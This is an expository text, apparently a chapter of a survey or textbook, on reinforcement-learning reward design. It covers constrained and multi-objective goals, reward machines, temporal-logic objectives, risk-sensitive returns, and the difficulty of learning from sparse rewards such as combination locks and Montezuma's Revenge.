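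### A taxi on an energy budget

Constrained problems pose a more practical challenge to independence. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári discusses problems with several reward functions, where the agent maximises one and the others restrict its policy. He observes that people often find it easiest to specify a problem this way.

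Suppose the taxi company wants as many trips as possible, provided that the average energy margin is at least zero. Call the number of trips in a day r1 and the energy left over from the day's budget r2. There are three daily plans, written as (r1, r2):

- A = (1, 0): one trip, exactly on budget
- B = (3, −2): three trips, two units over budget
- C = (0, 2): no trips, two units under budget

The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the budget. Suppose it flips a fair coin each morning and uses plan C on tails. If it uses A on heads, the averages are (0.5, 1). If it uses B on heads, they are (1.5, 0). Both mixtures are within budget, and using B gives three times as many trips, so the company now prefers B on heads. Mixing C into both options has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can fall outside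 their theorem.

The same goal breaks continuity. Suppose three plans are worth (3, 0), (1, 0) and (5, −2). A gamble between the first and third plans is over budget on average if the third has any chance of being chosen, which makes the gamble worse than the second plan. If the third has no chance, the gamble is just the first plan, which is better than the second. So no gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second, as continuity requires.

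Strict priorities also violate continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues formalise "safety first" as the rule that any chance of disaster is worse than every safe option, so no gamble that risks disaster is exactly as good as a safe option. They build on the work of Melvin Hausner, who proved in 1954 that a goal that satisfies the other three axioms about gambles still has utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers. We compare two lists by their first entries and, if those tie, by the next.

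But few designers may want safety first in this sense. Every taxi journey carries some risk of a crash, so if staying in the depot carries less, a taxi with this goal never leaves. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives which allow no trade-off may be less common in practice. Budgets seem a more serious problem for the axioms, because organisations set them all the time.

### Merging several objectives into one reward

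The obvious way to handle trips and energy with one reward is to put a price on energy and add. Skalse and Abate prove that nothing else works. If a task's ranking of policies depends on several rewards and any single Markov reward reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards reproduces it too:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

As in the museum example, a policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the discounted time the policy spends on that action in that state. Each objective and the value under the merged reward are therefore linear functions of those times. Two policies that score the same on every objective must also have the same merged value, because the ranking depends only on those scores. A linear function that stays fixed whenever k other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect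 the ranking.

Skalse and Abate compare this to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about societies. If a group's preferences have a utility function, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Except in degenerate cases, such as a limit that every policy already meets, the theorem excludes four natural ways of combining objectives:

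- strict priorities, such as safety first and speed second
- the best worst case, which ranks a policy by its lowest score on any objective
- thresholds, which count how many objectives reach a target
- constraints, such as the taxi's budget

The goal of maximising the worst score across several objectives cannot be written as a weighted sum of them. Suppose one policy scores (10, 0) on two objectives and another scores (0, 10), so each has a worst score of 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected scores of (5, 5), with a worst score of 5. Under a weighted sum, a mixture's value always lies between the values of the policies being mixed, so it can never be better than both.

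We can watch the same thing happen to the taxi. Within its budget, the best the company can do is to flip a coin between B and C, for 1.5 trips a day. Let the single reward be trips plus w times the energy margin:

| Daily plan | Average trips and margin | w = 0.7 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (3, −2) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| C | (0, 2) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| B or C by coin flip | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
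| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the energy penalty is slightly below 0.75, the taxi chooses B every day and breaks the budget, and if it is slightly above, the taxi chooses C and never carries anyone. At exactly 0.75, B, C and all mixtures of the two are equally good, so the coin flip is optimal, but so is choosing B every day.

If a goal has strict priorities, a designer who knows the environment and needs only the best policy can get it from one reward. Suppose every alternative to the safest policy raises the chance of a crash by at least one in ten thousand, and everything else the designer cares about varies by at most 10 points. Then any crash penalty above 100,000 points makes the safest policy optimal. The same penalty may be too small in another environment, where the difference in risk is one in a million. The theorem also still applies, because it is about the ranking of all policies,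 including the imperfect ones that a learner passes through. For the taxi's budget, however, no single reward makes the coin flip the only best plan.

The theorem assumes that all the objectives share one discount factor. If they don't, even a plain sum of them may be impossible to write as a reward on state transitions. Suppose the taxi serves two people, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and one with 0.5, and at each step it can earn either one point for the first person or two for the second. At the first step, the second person's two points count for more. Ten steps later, the first person's point counts as about 0.35 and the second person's two points as about 0.002. The taxi should serve the second person early and the first person later, even if it is in the same state both times, but a reward that doesn't depend on the time can't require that. The title of *Consistent Aggregation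 of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general result.

### Whether a goal that breaks the axioms is still a goal

In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) conclude that a scalar reward, a single number, is the wrong signal for an agent with conflicting objectives. They would use a vector, a list with one number for each objective. They argue that weighted sums restrict the solutions an agent can find, and they expect several rewards to be easier to write than one that balances everything. Separate rewards also help when priorities change. If the price of electricity doubles, a taxi that has learned about trips and energy separately can reweigh them, while one that has learned only from their sum has to learn a new policy.

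The last two arguments are good reasons to use vectors, but they concern writing the reward and learning from it, and would hold even if one reward could express every goal. To express a goal, a list of scores still needs a rule for choosing between lists. If that rule is a weighted sum, one reward would have been enough. Bowling and colleagues point out that any other rule can express more only by breaking at least one axiom.

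Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, since animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and many other drives. Hamidi and Deacon, who also criticise scalar reward, think this argument is insufficient. A fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and if their relative importance depends on the situation, the state can include the situation. They think the difficulty is that many drives act as limits. An animal has to keep its temperature within a survivable range and gains nothing by maximising it, so its goals resemble the taxi's budget.

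So the dispute is about goals like the budget. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that a goal which breaks the axioms isn't rational, and that nobody should expect a reward to express it. Bowling and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that constrained problems don't always respect "our notion of 'goals and purposes'". Psychologists have long known that people's choices break the axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is separate from how they could express a goal. They describe their theorem as neither affirming nor refuting the hypothesis.

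It can be argued that the taxi company is irrational. On a morning when the coin comes up heads, the company is due to use plan B, even though plan A is available and it ranks A above B. If it consults its goal again after the flip, it will abandon the plan it chose under the same goal before the flip. Independence rules out this kind of inconsistency.

The company can reasonably answer that its budget applies to the average over all mornings, not to each day, and that dropping B whenever the coin lands on heads would just mean fewer trips.

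The defender assumes that a goal is a judgement about individual histories, which we then average. The company's goal is about the average itself, and Vamplew and colleagues consider such goals legitimate as they stand. Calling a goal irrational is fairly convincing when someone prefers fast to cheap, cheap to smooth and smooth to fast, but much less so when someone has an energy budget.

How widely the independence axiom applies is a modelling choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it only to chance events in the environment that are resolved before the agent acts, not to the agent's own randomness. An agent can then value acting unpredictably without breaking any axiom. The taxi's budget would still violate independence, because the taxi's preference reverses in the same way if the chance comes from the weather instead of the coin.

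In practice, the two camps differ less than their arguments suggest. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many recent methods for several objectives still optimise a weighted sum at their core. Even methods with explicit constraints often do this, adjusting the weights during training. For the taxi, such a method would move w up and down around 0.75.

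Researchers can also train on a non-linear combination directly, for example one that gives less and less credit for extra trips. The right adjustment to the policy then depends on the slope of the combination at the true averages, but the agent has only estimates of those averages, and putting estimates into a curved function introduces a bias. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method that overcomes this. The number of samples it needs to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as 1/ε², the same rate as for ordinary reinforcement learning. Going beyond weighted sums therefore doesn't have to make learning much slower, at least for combinations of this type.

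### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho suggest treating reward as a notation whose meaning is the preference it stands for, in the way that linguists separate the form of a sentence from its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward leaves the designer's preferences unchanged, so the two reward functions mean the same thing, much as an active sentence and its passive version do. On this view, the five axioms determine which preferences a reward function can express.

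Other notations can express more than Markov reward can. Abel and Ho's examples include constraints, strict priorities and "satisficing" goals, which require only a good enough result. Markov reward is attractive because it makes values easy to compute, one step at a time, and Abel and Ho suspect that the field settled on its conventions partly for that reason.

Whether a designer should begin with the reward or with the preference remains open. Reinforcement learning has usually begun with the reward. For the taxi, that would mean setting a penalty for energy use and finding out later which plan scores highest. A company that began by comparing A, B and C would find the reversal and know before any training that no such penalty could express its budget.

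## Goals that depend on history, and rewards with memory

Suppose a robot has to fetch a coffee and then deliver it to a desk, and its state records only which square of the office floor it is on. Arriving at the desk with a coffee and arriving without one are the same transition, so they earn the same reward. If that reward is 1, the robot goes straight to the desk without fetching the coffee. If the designer also rewards visits to the coffee station, the robot may just keep visiting the station.

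The policy has the same problem as the reward. In a corridor with the station at the left end and the desk at the right, the robot should move left before it has the coffee and right afterwards, which a policy based on position alone can't do.

Both problems go away if the state also records whether the robot has the coffee. A reward of 1 for arriving at the desk with the coffee then expresses the task, and a memoryless policy can carry it out.

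So whether a reward is Markov depends on what the designer counts as the state. If the state contained everything that has happened so far, every reward would be Markov, including the one Bowling and colleagues build from changes in utility. But the robot would never be in the same state twice, so it could learn only by generalising from one history to another.

Recording even a little of the past can greatly increase the number of states. An office with 100 squares has 200 states once the robot records whether it has the coffee, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number, so ten facts make 102,400. The robot that had to put everything back where it stood at breakfast needs far more, because 20 objects with 30 possible places each could have been arranged in about 3.5 × 10²⁹ ways. Designers therefore want to store only as much of the past as the task requires.

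### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, store the past in a finite automaton, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of internal states and moves between them when certain events happen. A reward machine has four parts:

- a list of events that a detector can report, such as "at the coffee station"
- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state and, usually, some that end the task
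- a rule that gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the latest events
- a reward function R(s, a, s') for each machine state

After each move, the detector reports the events, the current machine state's reward function gives the reward, and the machine moves to its next state. In their coffee task, the robot must also avoid stepping on decorations, which break. The machine needs two states, "needs coffee" and "has coffee", besides the end. A run might go like this:

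| Robot's move | Event | Machine state | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders to the desk | Desk | Needs coffee | 0 | Needs coffee |
| Reaches the station | Coffee | Needs coffee | 0 | Has coffee |
| Crosses empty floor | None | Has coffee | 0 | Has coffee |
| Returns to the desk | Desk | Has coffee | 1 | Finished |

Stepping on a decoration at any point would have ended the task with no reward. The two visits to the desk earn different rewards, so the reward is Markov in the robot's position and the machine state together, but not in the position alone. Any standard learning method therefore works on these pairs and keeps its usual guarantees.

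The machine has a finite number of states, so it can't count without limit. It can reward the third coffee and no other by using one state for each coffee so far. It can't require the robot to return as many mugs as it took, unless there is a limit on the number of mugs. Someone also has to build the detector.

A Markov reward can still be hard to learn from. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared an ordinary learner, which saw both the position and the machine state, with learners that could also use the machine's rules. One of their methods, called reuse here, learns from each move as if it had been made in every machine state. Suppose the robot reaches the desk before it has a coffee. The ordinary learner learns only that going to the desk doesn't get it coffee. A learner with reuse also works out, from the machine's rules, what reward the same move would have earned if the robot had been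 carrying a coffee, so it learns the way to the desk too. Another method, called subtasks here, trains a separate policy for each step, such as "get the coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses between them.

Both methods beat the ordinary learner in all the experiments. With four office tasks and 60 runs, the reuse method quickly learned to do every task optimally. The subtask method learned faster at first but settled on worse policies, because each subtask's policy ignores what comes next. For example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station even if a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

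In a harder experiment, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 time steps. By the end of training, reuse averaged nine laps and subtasks about six, since subtasks ran at full speed and overshot the turns. The ordinary learner was no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. Its state contained all the memory the task needed and its reward was correct, so its problem was learning, not expression. (In another task, the robot had to run past several markers to a distant point. There subtasks did best, because hurrying to the next marker was the right thing to do.)

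### Tasks written in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation that engineers first used to specify how a system should behave, so that they could verify it. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic:

- X a: a is true at the next step
- F a: a is true eventually
- G a: a is always true
- a U b: a stays true until b becomes true, which must happen eventually

Without the decorations, the coffee task is F (coffee and F desk), which means that eventually the robot has the coffee, and eventually after that it is at the desk. "Swing the pendulum up and keep it up" is F G up. The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that its run, which may go on forever, satisfies the formula.

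Scoring behaviour by the probability that it satisfies a formula removes the discount factor, which can distort a task. Suppose a safe route delivers the coffee in 20 steps, and a short cut takes 10 but has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a decoration. With a reward of 1 for delivery without a breakage and a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route is worth about 0.12 and the short cut about 0.31. Under a formula that requires delivery and forbids breakages, the safe route scores 1 and the short cut 0.9.

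However, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no learning algorithm can give a standard guarantee for most formulas. The guarantee is that, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ the designer picks, the agent will find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

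Their counterexample amounts to a room with two buttons. Each press of one button opens a door to the goal with a small probability p, while each press of the other drops the agent into a pit with no way out with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The task is F goal, and the agent doesn't know which button is which, though it can start again during training.

An agent that knew the right button could press it until the door opened, and would succeed with certainty however small p was. An agent that doesn't know the right button can only guess until some press has an effect. To have at most a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, it needs at least ln(0.2)/ln(1 − p) presses, which is about 1,600 if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p either, no number of presses fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough.

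Yang and colleagues show that a formula can have the guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Deliver the coffee within 500 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually deliver the coffee" and "never break a decoration" don't. For formulas that meet it, they prove the guarantee by adding a record of progress to the state and using an ordinary reward.

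A discounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal also comes with a guarantee of learnability, partly because it sets a different task, in which distant success hardly counts. If γ is 0.9 and p is one in a million, even the right button is worth only about 0.00001, because the goal is probably so far off. Guessing wrong therefore reduces the discounted reward by almost nothing, while under the formula it turns certain success into certain failure.

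Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed many more samples for a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy. A designer can recover a guarantee by setting a deadline, or by giving the agent the smallest transition probability it might face. An algorithm can also report a bound on how far from optimal its policy might be when time runs out, although in the worst case this bound is useless.

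### Risk and the total so far

In an example from Skalse and Abate, a designer might prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble averages 5.5. For a single choice, the designer can lower the reward for the good outcome from 11 to 9, which brings the gamble's average down to 4.5.

But people who dislike risk usually care about the total, and economists often model this with a utility that grows more and more slowly, such as the square root of the total. The best choice then depends on what the agent has already earned:

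| Already earned | Average utility of a sure 5 | Average utility of 11 or 0 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 | Sure 5 |
| 100 | 10.25 | 10.27 | Gamble |

If the state doesn't record earnings, the agent can't choose correctly in both cases. This goal satisfies the first four axioms from the last section but violates the fifth, because the past changes what the designer wants next.

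Suppose two Markov rewards have the same discount factor of at least 0.5, and their returns rank every infinite sequence of states and actions in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that one return is then the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So replacing the first reward with another can't produce a return equal to the square root or logarithm of the original, except in trivial cases.

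The theorem covers all sequences, including ones that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, the designer can transform the return in any way, because the state reveals the history.

Bowling and colleagues describe a smaller case in which the designer penalises variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A coin flip first pays the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses an action that pays 0 or 1. Let the score be the mean total minus four times its variance:

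| Second choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Opposite of the first payoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A memoryless policy can't follow the rule "choose the opposite of the first payoff" if the state doesn't record that payoff, and choosing at random does no better than always choosing 1. Every Markov reward has an optimal memoryless policy, so no Markov reward can make this rule the only optimal one. Adding the first payoff to the state lets the agent follow it.

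Finding a reward for it takes more work. Variance is measured from the mean, and the mean depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, replace the mean with a guess, y. In the coin example, the agent keeps its total in the state and in effect receives

total − 4 × (total − y)²

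If y = 1, totals of 0, 1 and 2 give rewards of −4, 1 and −2, so the agent does best by choosing the opposite and finishing on 1. Setting y to anything other than a policy's mean total can only lower that policy's score, because the average squared distance from a number is smallest when that number is the mean. So the designer can search for the y that gives the highest score.

Xia and Yu's algorithm finds the best policy for the current y, sets y to that policy's mean, and repeats. It can stop at a suboptimal policy. If y starts at 1.5, the three totals give rewards of −9, 0 and 1, and the best policy is "always 1". Its mean is 1.5, so the algorithm stops with a score of 0.5. Xia and Yu prove only that the algorithm reaches a local optimum in general, though it reaches the global optimum under a condition that a standard investment problem meets. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision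 Processes* (2011) had already shown that finding the highest mean under a limit on variance is NP-hard in some cases.

### Goals about the final total

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a wider range of goals. It adds a "stock" to the state, which starts at a value the designer chooses and then accumulates rewards. If an agent should collect exactly three apples, the stock can start at −3 and rise by 1 with each apple, and the agent's goal is to finish with the stock as close to zero as possible. The agent's reward is the reduction in the stock's distance from zero, so the first three apples earn +1 each and a fourth earns −1. This is again a change in utility, but the agent needs to know only a running total, not the whole history. Starting the stock at −2 makes the same agent collect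 two apples.

With discounting, a reward r changes the stock from c to (c + r)/γ. Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards in the same units. With γ = 0.9, an agent that is 3 short of its target and earns nothing now needs a return of 3.33 from the next step onwards.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward on the state and stock can express a goal only if the goal amounts to maximising the average of some function of the final total. With discounting, the designer's preferences must also stay the same when all the totals are multiplied by γ. For example, no such reward can express the goal "any chance of finishing below zero is equally unacceptable", which treats a one-in-a-million chance of a loss as no better than a certain loss. A method that tracks the whole distribution of returns, instead of only the average, can still optimise this goal if runs have a maximum length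 and there is no discounting.

They also trained a neural network that received the stock as an extra input. By changing the starting stock, they could make one trained agent finish the video game Pong with different specific scores.

A running total would also help the taxi company whose energy budget no single reward could express. If the state includes the energy saved so far, the company can give a reward of 1 for each trip and a large penalty whenever that total falls below zero. The taxi then saves two units of energy by staying in one day and uses them to make three trips the next. It averages 1.5 trips a day, the same as with the coin flip. This goal is stricter than the original, which limited only the average margin, but the company might well prefer it.

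### What the agent could have done

The doorway that locks in only one building showed that no single reward expresses "you should always be able to return to the start" in every environment, although each environment has some reward that does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, because they concern what is possible rather than what happens. They define a modal reward R(s, a, P), which depends on the environment's transition probabilities P as well as the state and action. For this task, it might be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which no route leads back to the start. In any one environment, a reward that doesn't depend on P can express the same task as a modal reward. They prove that no single such reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on P makes no real difference.

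Giving the reward memory doesn't fix this. Two buildings might have identical storerooms, except that in one of them the door locks behind anyone who enters. In each building, a robot walks in and stacks boxes for the rest of the day. The two histories are identical, so any reward computed from them is the same, however much of the past it uses. Yet only one robot has broken the rule, because only one can no longer leave. LTL has the same limitation, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run. If that robot tries the handle, its history will show that the door is locked, but by then it is already trapped.

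Knowledge of the environment fixes this. If the state records which doors lock, a penalty for going through one works in both buildings. An agent with a model of its environment could also check for a route back before each move. Skalse and Abate outline an approach to a wide class of modal tasks. But the model has to be right about doors the robot hasn't tried, and the rule forbids trying them.

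Modal instructions can provide some protection against such errors. Skalse and Abate suggest telling a robot to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger, instead of only the dangerous states themselves. This leaves a margin of safety if the training simulator underestimates a risk.

A designer could also test directly whether the robot can get back to the start. During training, a bell rings at random times, and the robot earns a reward if it returns soon afterwards. Once the state includes the bell and the time since it rang, this is an ordinary reward on transitions, and the designer doesn't need to know which doors lock. A trapped robot misses the reward, but nothing prevents it from getting trapped, and it will probably lock itself in a few times before it learns. The designer therefore has to train it in a simulator, or somewhere with a person who can let it out.

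## Sparse rewards and the cost of finding them

The tidying robot had a correct reward, even though it would have waited about ten years for its first full toy box. Someone who knew the environment could have used that reward to work out exactly what to do, but the robot couldn't, because every reward it received early in training was zero.

A correct reward can be hard to learn from for different reasons:

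- A sparse reward is the same on nearly every transition the untrained agent meets. In the Atari game Pitfall, according to *Go-Explore* (2019), only 32 positive rewards lie scattered over 255 rooms.
- A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. A backgammon program whose only reward is 1 for a win gets useful results straight away, since even random play beats random play half the time. But it has to work out which of its many moves made the difference.
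- A deceptive reward at first favours behaviour that leads away from the goal. In Mountain Car, a small car must get out of a valley. Reaching the top earns 100 points, but using the engine costs a little at every step, so any attempt that falls short scores worse than sitting still. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, found that PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, quickly learned to do nothing and never got past that.

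A single game can have more than one of these problems. Many actions in Pitfall carry small penalties, which discourage an agent from exploring to find the 32 rewards.

### The combination lock

The standard example of a sparse reward is a combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. The lock has H positions in a row and two actions at each. The right action moves the agent to the next position, and the wrong one sends it to a dead end, where it stays for the rest of the episode. The right action at the last position gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0.

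With H = 20, an agent that acts at random opens the lock once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes on average. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has received only zero rewards. If Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, they stay there until the first success, so it has no basis for preferring either action in any state. The usual method of taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally doesn't help, because the estimates are all equal. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with problems that involve only one choice per episode, where the same method works, but more slowly than it could.

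Now suppose the agent can see which position it is in and records what each action did there. It repeats the action that worked at each solved position, then tries a new action at the first unsolved one. If that leads to the dead end, the other action must be the right one. Each failed episode therefore reveals the right action at one position, and the agent opens the lock by episode 21 at the latest.

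| Positions | Random play, average episodes | With a record, most episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 41 |

With A actions at each position, the record-keeper needs at most H(A − 1) + 1 episodes, and random play needs A^H on average.

An algorithm called UCB-VI does something similar in any environment with a manageable number of states, including ones where actions have random results. Before each episode it does the following:

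1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the number of times each action has led to each next state.
2. It works backwards from the last step, estimating the value of each action as its reward plus the average estimated value of the next state.
3. It adds a bonus to each estimate. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.
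4. It follows the policy that looks best under these inflated estimates.

This is called optimism because the agent treats an action as good until it has evidence otherwise. If the action is good, the agent earns the reward, and if it isn't, n goes up and the bonus shrinks. With S states, the number of episodes UCB-VI needs before its average shortfall is below ε grows polynomially, roughly as H²S²A/ε².

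*Foundations* assumes in its analysis of UCB-VI that the agent knows the whole reward function before it starts, and notes that this hardly changes the difficulty. In the lock, an agent with that knowledge would know the right action at position 20 but would still have to find the other 19. Finding them by random play would still take 524,288 episodes on average. By episode 21, the record-keeper had learned only from watching which actions led where, and all of its rewards before the last one were zero.

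### When every observation is new

Keeping a record works only if the agent can recognise a position when it returns. Suppose it sees the lock through a camera, and every step produces a new picture, whether the agent is in the dead end or back at a position it has visited before. If it goes wrong at position 3, it doesn't notice, and when it gets 0 at the end, it can't tell where the mistake was. Since no picture comes up twice, every count is 1 and the bonuses don't help it decide what to try.

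Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, use locks of this kind to ask what sort of access to the environment would help. The agent has a list of candidate policies and must find one that does nearly as well as the best on the list. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs grows like this:

| Access | What the agent can do | Episodes needed |
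|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | Start from the beginning each time | Exponential in H |
| Local simulator | Also return to any state it has already visited | Exponential in H |
| Generative model | Try any action in any state, visited or not | Exponential in H |
| Exploratory resets | Also start from states drawn from a distribution that covers wherever the candidates go | Exponential in H, unless the list is "complete" |
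| Exploratory resets and a local simulator | Both | Polynomial, if the pictures come from few underlying states and the resets cover them well enough |

A list of policies is complete if, for every policy on it and every step, it also contains a policy that takes the best action at that step, assuming the agent follows the original policy afterwards. Few lists meet this condition.

The generative model's failure is surprising because, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out, such access removes the need to explore when there are few states. In the plain 20-step lock, 40 queries reveal everything. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues build a lock in which pictures of the dead end outnumber pictures of the right path by 2^H to 1, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, each picture the agent asks about has roughly a one-in-a-million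 chance of being useful.

Exploratory resets avoid this problem by starting the agent on the right path some of the time. To stop the resets from helping, the paper adds decoy states, which behave like the right path except that the right sequence of actions ends in a reward of 0 and a wrong last action ends in a reward of 1. A run that finishes in the dead end now gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. A quarter of the resets land on the right path, a quarter on decoys and half in the dead end, so any fixed sequence of actions, right or wrong, gets a reward of 1 exactly half the time.

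If the agent can also return to a particular picture, it can try the same last action there many times. The right action always produces a reward on the right path, never on a decoy, and about half the time in the dead end. The agent can use these rates to sort the final pictures and then work backwards through the lock.

The 2025 paper left open how many samples learning takes with resets alone when the list is known to contain the optimal policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, August 2026) settled this. The number of samples is still exponential in H if the resets cover every state that some policy can reach, but it is exponential in √H if they cover the results of every action from every state, even states that no policy reaches. The algorithm that achieves this learns the last √H steps first, by trying random sequences, and then the block before that. For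 a lock of 100 steps, the exponent falls from around 100 to around 10, which means far fewer samples, though the growth is still not polynomial.

These are worst cases in which the pictures have no useful resemblance to one another, whereas two views of the same room usually look alike. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that ordinary play is enough if the agent has a manageable list of rules for turning pictures into positions that includes a correct one. If the agent instead has a list of value functions that includes the optimal one, a local simulator is enough in environments like these. The bounds don't rule out learning from a camera, but they show that the agent needs some prior knowledge of which pictures to treat as the same place, and that a correct reward doesn't supply it.

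### Working out which action deserved the credit

Even an agent that reaches rewards regularly has to solve the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier actions caused them. Suppose an agent makes 101 yes-or-no choices in each run and then receives a single reward, R, equal to the number it got right. At first it chooses at random. For each choice t, a policy-gradient method adjusts the policy by an amount proportional to

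gₜ = (R − average R) × cₜ

where cₜ is +½ if the choice was right and −½ if it was wrong. (The method doesn't need to know which it was. It only compares the run with the average, and we are measuring its push relative to the right answer.)

The amount by which R exceeds its average is just the sum of all 101 values of c. So

gₜ = cₜ² + cₜ × (sum of the other 100 values of c)

The first term is always ¼ and pushes towards the right answer. The second is noise from the other choices, which averages zero but has a standard deviation of ½ × 5 = 2.5, ten times the first term. Averaging over N runs divides this standard deviation by √N, so the agent needs 100 runs to bring it down to the size of the first term. If each choice earned its own reward immediately, and the method credited only that choice, there would be no second term and one run would be enough.

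In this example, the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the length of the run, because each right choice raises the total reward a little, whatever the other choices were. Delay alone therefore makes learning only moderately harder. In the combination lock, a right choice adds no reward unless all the others are right too, so the gradient estimate from a 20-step lock is zero in all but about one run in a million.

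The same problem arises if the agent plays at random and uses the results to estimate how good a particular policy is. It can keep the runs that matched the policy and multiply their returns by A^H to make up for the runs it discarded. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this estimate is correct on average but has a variance of about A^H. For the right policy in our lock, one run in 1,048,576 contributes 1,048,576 and the others contribute nothing.

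Methods that estimate values have a different problem. When Q-learning first opens the lock, only its estimate for the last action changes, because each update covers just one transition. To raise the estimate at position 19, the agent has to reach position 20 again, which takes another 524,288 episodes on average. It then has to reach position 19 again to raise the estimate at position 18, and so on. The estimate at position 1 rises above zero only after about 2.1 million episodes.

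### A lock with misleading rewards

Agarwal and colleagues tested several methods on a harder lock, in which the reward is deceptive as well as sparse. The agent's first action takes it into one of two locks. At every step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end. Reaching the far end of one lock gives a reward of 5, and reaching the far end of the other gives 2, but each correct step gives a reward of −1/H, for a total of −1. The best policy reaches the end of the better lock and gets a net reward of 4. An agent that goes straight to a dead end gets 0, which is more than it would get by going halfway and then failing.

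They compared three methods. The first was plain PPO. The second was PPO with a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND). It trains one neural network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar observations, so the size of the error can serve as a bonus for novelty. The third was their own method, PC-PG, which keeps its earlier policies, uses them to reach places it has already explored, and gives a bonus for going where those policies rarely go. The table gives the share of 20 training runs in which each method succeeded:

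| Method | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO learned to go to the dead end. With the RND bonus, the agent explored one lock to the end, but by then its policy was almost deterministic and it never went back to try the other. It therefore found the better lock about half the time. PC-PG kept the policies that led into both locks, so it could return to the one it hadn't finished.

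PC-PG's developers chose this lock because it is difficult in just these ways, so it suits their method. Even so, the comparison shows that a novelty bonus got the agent past the misleading penalties, but that the agent also needed a memory of how to return to places it had left.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers have worked on this problem for a decade using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about a treasure hunter in an underground pyramid. The first reward is in the first of 24 rooms. To earn it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and pick up a key. DQN, which had made deep reinforcement learning famous by playing Atari games from the screen, still scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

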